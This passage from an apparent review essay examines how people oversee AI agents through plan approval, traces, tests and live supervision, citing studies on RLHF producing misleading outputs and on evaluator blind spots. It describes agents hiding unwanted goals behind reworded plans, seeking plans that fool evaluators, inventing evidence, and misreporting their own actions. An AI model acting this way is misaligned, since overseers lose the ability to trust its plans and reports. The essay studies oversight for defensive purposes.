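A suspicious step lowers the score less in a longer plan. One unexplained action among four gives a score of 75%, but among twenty it gives 95%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that redundant actions might inflate the score, but think it unlikely that a planner could add them freely, because the label depends on context and redundant actions tend to look pointless. A written plan offers less protection against such padding, since a line such as "review the results" suits nearly any task.

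### What approval selects for

If a developer keeps only the plans that evaluators approve, this selection can have a similar effect to deliberately making plans explicable, but it is less visible.

1. An agent could write many different plans for the same task.
2. Evaluators approve some of these more often than others, partly because the plans are better and partly because of their wording, length or familiarity.
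3. The developer rewards approved plans, so the agent writes more plans like them.
4. Problems that evaluators notice become rarer, while those they miss remain.
5. Eventually, most plans contain little that evaluators would object to, whether or not the agents' goals are good, and approval no longer distinguishes between them.

Extending the earlier discrimination example shows how quickly this could happen. As before, 60% of agents with an unwanted goal write plans with some sign of it, and evaluators object to 80% of plans with the sign and 10% of those without. Suppose half of the agents start with an unwanted goal. After each round, the developer keeps agents in proportion to how often evaluators approved their plans, and each agent always writes the same kind of plan.

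| Rounds of selection | Approval rate | Agents with the unwanted goal | Those whose plans show a sign of it | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 50% | 60% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 84% | 35% | 25% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 89% | 30% | 7% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 90% | 29% | 2% | 0.01 |

Selection at first removes many agents with the unwanted goal. But it can remove only those that reveal themselves, so the share of agents with that goal levels off at about 29%. By then, evaluators approve nearly as many plans as this false-alarm rate allows, and their approval provides almost no evidence of an agent's goal.

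The outcome depends on what training can change most easily. If an agent could avoid showing the sign of an unwanted goal only by giving up that goal, selection would produce better agents. But in a short plan written in ordinary prose, an agent can easily keep the goal and change a few words, so selection will tend to produce better wording instead.

Gains in approval can also overstate gains in quality. Suppose an evaluator's score for a plan is the sum of its real quality and an appeal unrelated to quality, and both follow bell curves. When a developer picks the plan with the highest score, the expected gain in score divides between quality and appeal in proportion to their variances. If both vary equally, half of the gain comes from quality. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of appeal, only a fifth does. Quality's share is therefore smallest when the agent's plans are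 all about equally good, perhaps because the agent has reached the limit of its ability.

### Agents that want a good evaluation

None of this assumes that an agent wants approval, since it may write persuasive plans out of habit, without considering the reader. Some alignment researchers have separately argued against building agents that aim to have their plans rated highly.

A mother who wants her child to work hard at school might try to make the child care about hard work, or only about whether she thinks it is working hard. In the first case the child would look for ways to work hard, but in the second it would have a reason to study her blind spots. Likewise, an agent that cares about evaluations has a reason to search for plans that the evaluator overrates. It doesn't need to interfere with the evaluator or the scoring system, because a sufficiently misleading plan would get a high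 score anyway.

The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is that the top-rated one owes its rating to an evaluator's mistake. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to judge correctly every plan the agent might find, including those that exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. The designers would have built a system in which one part searches for plans that fool another, and they would have to spend effort defending against it.

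The researchers accept that the problem is mild when an agent has few options. If every plan were a sequence of three steps from a list of 20, there would be 20³ = 8,000 possible plans, and a developer could check many of them in advance. A few paragraphs of English allow far more plans. A fixed vocabulary would therefore limit how persuasive plans could be, but it would also exclude some of the details that reveal intent.

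Critics of the argument reply that giving an agent the right goal directly is just as hard. The mother might end up with a child who values difficulty rather than hard work, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while their grades fall. Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because the process the agent uses to generate them may already favour the wrong ones.

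They also reply that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit the remaining mistakes. Such an evaluator might examine the reasoning that produced the plan, or even the record of the agent's training. The critics concede that an evaluator who sees only the finished plan would be much easier to fool.

Defenders of giving an agent its goal directly reply that an agent with an imperfect version of the right goal may make a bad plan by mistake, but has no reason to look for plans that fool its evaluator. An agent that wants high ratings does have a reason, so someone has to restrain it for as long as it runs. Critics doubt that this difference makes imperfect goals safe, because a capable agent could pursue a slightly wrong goal very successfully. In one exchange, the two sides agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, though the defender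 of the original argument still preferred direct goals.

The dispute is theoretical and concerns agents that can search much more widely than most current ones. But even the critics' argument depends on evaluators having far more information than three lines of text.

### Evidence from training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models after they have learned to predict text. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes outputs better or only more convincing.

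The researchers used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general chat preferences. In the other task, the model wrote a program. The researchers had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests for each problem.

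Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run them. Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but it considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
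|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers. The last column is the most informative because it covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were approving more wrong outputs on the same material.

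The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Wen and colleagues had not told the models to mislead anyone. They also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately trained into another model, but it did no better than chance on their own models' misleading outputs.

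The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which few people could read in the three minutes allowed. Evaluators with more time would probably have made fewer errors. The percentages also come from models much weaker than current ones, and no one judged a plan or an agent's intentions. But approving a plan may be harder in one respect, because the students could run the programs, while a plan's evaluator can't watch it being carried out first.

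In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. If people hold their preferences between plans as loosely, their approvals may partly reflect how the question was asked. Wu also corrupted half of the preference data. Choosing outputs by the resulting reward score was then no better than choosing at random, yet the scores kept rising. If the corruption reversed preferences, the chance-level result is unsurprising, because half-reversed data carry no information about which output people preferred. The rising scores are more troubling, because a developer who looked only at them would think that training was working.

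*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when preference data can bias the reward and make a model more likely to agree uncritically with its users. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies a possible remedy, training through debate, when AI feedback replaces human feedback.

For plans, the best evidence comes from the Planorama experiment, in which people compared plans and then followed them. Balepur and colleagues also scored the plans with six widely used reward models. In trivia, all six models agreed more often with people's preferences (60% to 66% of pairs) than with which plan helped people more (51% to 53%). In mathematics, only two models showed this pattern. Two others agreed equally often with both measures, and the remaining two agreed slightly more often with which plan helped more.

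The reward models did worse when a GPT-4o agent carried out the plans. Each reward model scored the plan that was more helpful to the agent higher in only 35% to 43% of pairs, below chance in both subjects. Training the agent's planner on these scores might therefore make its plans less useful to the agent. Length may be part of the reason in trivia, where the models used as judges favoured plans with more steps but the agent did better with fewer. Longer plans could also widen the plan–execution gap, because the agents that Oota and colleagues tested seldom completed them in order.

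### What would weaken the worry

The selection argument depends on plans being selected by approval. If they were selected by outcomes instead, a persuasive plan that led to lost files would count against the agent. Balepur and colleagues recommend basing feedback on what happens when people use a plan, but acknowledge that such feedback is expensive and hard to define for subjective tasks. *RLHS* (2025) explores a related approach that uses simulated hindsight to reduce misalignment from human feedback.

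Rewarding evaluators for being right isn't enough. Wen and colleagues paid people twice as much for a correct judgement about an answer as for an incorrect one, and training still produced outputs that misled them. Outcome scores would help evaluators learn which signs to trust, but the agent's reward must also depend on the outcome, including side effects such as lost files as well as the free-space reading.

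A developer could also keep evaluators' verdicts on plans out of training. The agent would then get no direct reward for persuasive wording, and the third step of the selection argument would fail. Some selection could still occur, because the developer might rewrite the agent's instructions until its plans looked good, or release whichever version users approved most often. The language model may also have learned a persuasive style from earlier training on other text. Keeping approvals out of training is therefore a matter of degree, and an evaluator would need to know how the developer had used past verdicts.

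The third safeguard is to make the agent's own work depend on the plan. If a sub-agent sees only the approved text, wording that misleads the evaluator about a step may also mislead the sub-agent, and the agent will perform worse. Training for good performance would then favour accurate instructions. This protects only the parts of the plan that the sub-agent needs in order to act. The sub-agent would use "Archive files untouched for five years" to choose files, so an error in that instruction would affect its work. It has no such use for "This will not disrupt anyone's work", so the agent could perform just as well if that sentence were false.

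## Do people judge better when they watch execution?

In a study by He and colleagues, people objected to flawed plans hardly more often than to sound ones. That counts against plan approval only if people judge better from something else, and the obvious alternative is execution. An evaluator can watch the agent act and stop it if necessary, or read its trace afterwards. The trace is the version of the trajectory that the interface displays, usually as short descriptions of steps with summaries and screenshots. The evaluator can also skip the steps and test the result. Researchers have mostly studied these methods separately, so comparing them with plan approval means drawing on experiments with different tasks and people.

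### Reading the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a system in which a person oversees an agent that uses a web browser, files and code. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks at once. The agent went wrong in 1 of 9 finished attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

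In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A plan to "look up the prices and compare them" would have contained neither choice, because the agent made both while carrying out the task.

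The third study is a better test of judgement. Twelve other employees each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each and free use of the web. They judged four answers using the standard trace and four using a new interface, which added lists of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. A symbol marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted.

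Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. The paper reports percentages and averages, which together imply these counts:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Discrimination | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
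| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People caught no more errors with the new interface, though they found them faster. Accuracy improved only because they raised two fewer false alarms.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases. The researchers had written the lists by hand, following the agent's account of its work, so the interface showed a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these marks may have raised people's confidence. But the study was small, and the confidence interval for this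 effect runs from almost nothing to very large.

Even with the standard trace, people did far better than the plan readers in He and colleagues' experiment, whose discrimination was close to zero. Other differences between the groups explain part of this gap. The trace readers had experience with agents, and many of them used the browser to do the task themselves. They also judged an existing answer, whereas the plan readers had to predict one. But seeing the execution probably helped too, because a trace can contain errors that the agent hadn't yet made when it wrote its plan. People whose only job was to check the answers still missed nearly half of the wrong ones.

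The second study suggests that condensing a trace into something like a plan removes much of this advantage. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the main steps in order, a short text explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed requirements and assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

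People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a list of sensible steps doesn't show how well the agent carried them out. People also struggled with the specification, which left out the sequence of steps. They consulted the full trace more often with it than with either of the other summaries, and they took longest with it.

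### Testing the finished work

An evaluator who can run the agent's work doesn't have to rely on a description of it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and question the agent. Before they could submit the code, it had to pass an automatic check, which they knew covered only basic functionality. Code with a silent defect passed this check.

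People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence that their solutions to these tasks met all the requirements at 4.13 on average. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

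Visible failures were much easier to catch. The check failed, a comment explained why, and nobody could hand over the code until the check passed. Dissanayake and colleagues write that people readily identified these failures, but a detection rate would mean little because the interface had already flagged them. They also don't report how often people objected to correct code, so readers can't calculate how well people distinguished faulty code from correct code.

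Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. In the billing task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge didn't reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund revealed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

People did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they tested something related to the requirements, and in 35 their test produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the person misread it.

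Checking free space after the storage agent runs would be like repeating the supplied example, because a careful agent and a careless one would both pass. A useful test would show what the agent does to an old file that another program is using.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, because people resolved 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times. It also depends on skill in Python, since beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Judging the result of an agent's work, like judging its plan, seems to require knowledge of the work.

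### Supervising an agent as it acts

Reading a trace or testing the result comes too late to prevent a purchase or a deletion, but a supervisor who watches the agent work could step in earlier. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) tested supervision on websites built to manipulate their users, for example with a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on eight others. The supervised runs were recordings that people could pause, let continue to signal approval, or skip to signal an objection.

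Averaged over sixteen kinds of manipulation, people avoided 72% when they did the tasks themselves and 85% when they supervised an agent. The paper's text reports an improvement in fourteen of the sixteen tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Each task had about eleven people per condition, so the result for any single task is uncertain.

Much of the supervisors' success came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in eleven tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation 98% of the time in the first eleven tasks, where people had little to do, and 54% of the time in the other five. The 54% rate is a more realistic estimate of what the supervisors contributed, and it is still better than the 33% people achieved on those five tasks by themselves.

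The score may also overstate how well the supervisors did, because every website contained a manipulation. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and these interruptions counted as successes even if the supervisors hadn't noticed the manipulation. On websites without manipulations, some of these interruptions would have been false alarms.

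The display split people's attention between a panel showing the agent's plan in text and another showing its actions as they happened. Most people looked back and forth, and some read only the plan. Eight described switching between the panels and often missing an action because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

People also saw less of the website when they followed the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. One person said of the agent's choice of product, "I did not even see other ones." A supervisor who watches every action may therefore still miss the alternatives the agent passed over, which a plan could have listed.

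In this experiment, the websites contained the manipulation, and Operator had no hidden goal. The results are therefore evidence of how well supervisors protect a helpful agent from such websites, and only indirect evidence of whether they would recognise an agent that did have a hidden goal.

### Fatigue, complacency and speed

Supervision takes sustained attention, which people find hard to give. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep receiving requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users have to pursue their own task while checking that the agent acts safely. Each request interrupts the task, and most requests are harmless, so approving them quickly is usually the right decision, except when a request is harmful. Mitchell and colleagues base this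 on earlier research and users' reports, and present no new measurements.

A run of successes can have a similar effect even without any requests. In the programming experiment, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the drop may be exaggerated, but it fits a worry about automation that Mitchell and colleagues trace to Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practiced and aware its operator is when they need to intervene. An agent whose unwanted goal affects one run in a hundred would typically reveal it after a long series of good runs, when the supervisor is least alert.

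Agents can also be hard to supervise live because tasks take a long time but individual actions happen quickly. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, largely because it took so long. Yet people supervising Operator missed actions that went by quickly. And if the storage agent deletes a folder with a single command, a supervisor who sees the command run has no time to stop it. Live supervision prevents harm only if the damage builds up gradually or the agent pauses before the decisive action.

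### How developers oversee agents in practice

These costs help explain why people who use agents for work seldom watch them act. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had long programming experience, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked on plans with it and reviewed its output afterwards, but rarely monitored the agent in real time.

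Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When something went wrong during a run, developers tended to notice indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. Some found correcting the agent mid-run unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, but they often took shortcuts when doing it. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding, "I don't care what it does in between." Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, or trusted the agent when it used a programming language they didn't know. However, one developer said they read and approved every line of serious software.

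Treating the plan as a record of execution is the riskiest of these shortcuts. The agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps on average, and a plan written in advance can't show which ones. The interviews also make plan approval look better by comparison. In an experiment, people who don't judge from the plan spend five minutes with the full trace. In a busy office, they may only glance at a summary, or at the same plan after the agent has finished.

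### What each view can catch

The plan, the live view and the finished record contain different evidence, so each can reveal different problems.

| Problem | Plan, before execution | Live view | Trace and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Only if it changes a stated step | Only if it changes an action the evaluator notices | Only if it changes the record or result; the evaluator can look again |
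| Missing step | Yes, if the evaluator knows the step is necessary | Hard, because nothing appears on the screen | Yes, if a test depends on the step |
| Wrong parameter | Only if the plan states it | Yes, if it stays visible long enough | Yes, if the evaluator checks that value |
| Side effect | Rarely | Only if it shows on the screen | Yes, if the evaluator inspects what else changed |
| Departure from plan | No | Yes, if the evaluator remembers the plan | Yes, by comparing the plan with the log |

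Watching execution helps people most with detecting wrong parameters, side effects and departures from the plan. It helps less with detecting a wrong goal, because an agent may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. For example, a storage agent whose only goal is to raise the free-space reading will treat files correctly on any server where careless deletion wouldn't raise it further.

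The "yes" entries also mean only that a view makes a judgment possible, and people often fail to make it. The credit card plan in He and colleagues' experiment lacked a necessary step, and few readers objected. In the pizza task, one agent's log listed three items as added when only two were in the basket, and the user believed the log. For the last two rows in particular, evaluators need a record that the agent doesn't write, because agents' own reports omit most of what they did.

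### Combining the views

A natural response is to use several checks and stop the agent if any of them raises an objection. This helps only if each check has some discrimination of its own. Suppose an evaluator judges plans as poorly as He and colleagues' participants (14% hits, 13% false alarms) and traces as well as people did with the standard Magentic-UI display (54% and 8%). If the two judgements are independent, the hit rate for the pair is

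1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.54) = 0.60

and the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Discrimination is 0.40, which is lower than the 0.46 from the trace alone. The plan check catches a few more bad runs but interrupts even more good ones. If the evaluator could object to 40% of bad plans and only 5% of good ones, discrimination for the pair would rise to 0.60.

In practice, a person's judgements of the plan and the trace are unlikely to be independent. Someone who has approved a sensible plan may read the trace more generously, as people seem to have done when they excused wrong answers that came from a reasonable process. A different person could review the trace, but they would need the plan to spot departures from it. They could read the trace first, write down any concerns, and then open the plan.

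Magentic-UI combines the views differently, by letting the user edit the plan before it runs, which the designers call co-planning, and take over the browser during execution. The agent must ask before it takes an action that can't be undone, and at the end it gives the user an answer with a summary of the process. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed valued co-planning because it let them settle decisions the agent would otherwise make inconsistently. One warned that an agent left alone would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make another.

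Co-planning therefore lets a person supply information, such as which archive to use, as well as approve or reject what the agent intends. That information leaves the agent fewer choices to make. People can provide it without being skilled at judging plans, a skill that editing didn't improve in He and colleagues' experiment. But co-planning can't settle choices that nobody foresees, such as what to do when the child's price is missing. Users of Magentic-UI asked for a clearer display of what had changed when the agent revised its plan, which would let them approve the changes without rereading the whole plan.

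Asking for confirmation only at consequential steps lets people oversee execution with less effort. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, confirming every action would have meant about 61 requests per session, while confirming only the 0.3% of actions that matched a pattern for hard-to-undo commands would have meant about one request every five or six sessions. Approval fatigue should be much less of a problem at that rate.

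However, someone has to decide in advance which steps are consequential. A pattern that recognises delete commands would miss a storage agent that moves files to a folder that empties itself every night. A confirmation request also gets people's attention without guaranteeing a good decision. Operator's supervisors almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, yet in the five tasks where it tended to ask, they fell for nearly half of the manipulations. Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request list what the agent inspected, which options it considered and any signs of manipulation it found. Some Magentic-UI users, who could only accept or reject the agent's proposal, also wanted to suggest an alternative.

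Co-planning and confirmation both miss choices that the agent makes without mentioning them and that no rule marks as consequential. The list of assumptions in the Magentic-UI experiments was meant to expose such choices. People praised it and a few used it to find errors, but the researchers had compiled it by hand. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to automate the search for these choices with a tool called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph.

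For a recorded session, the tool links each of the user's demands to the actions that followed and to the agent's response. It then groups related activities and keeps a reference from every item to the original record. It builds this graph without a language model. A language model then reads the organised record and picks out decisions the user should check. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user may have wanted to keep.

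The researchers tested eight language models on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user gave feedback. The models had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. Seven of the eight scored higher with the graph, and the range of scores rose from 0.26–0.51 out of 1 without it to 0.28–0.52 with it. The gains were larger in trials where the researchers had secretly changed a program's behavior in ways that its existing tests didn't detect. These changes resemble the silent defects that people missed.

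A tool that finds about half of the important choices could still help someone who would otherwise skim. But the requirements list in the Magentic-UI experiment also looked useful, and it raised people's confidence without helping them catch more wrong answers. Sun and colleagues measured how well models find unreported choices and illustrated the tool with five research tasks. It has yet to be tested whether people who receive the tool's warnings make better decisions or stop looking for the choices it missed.
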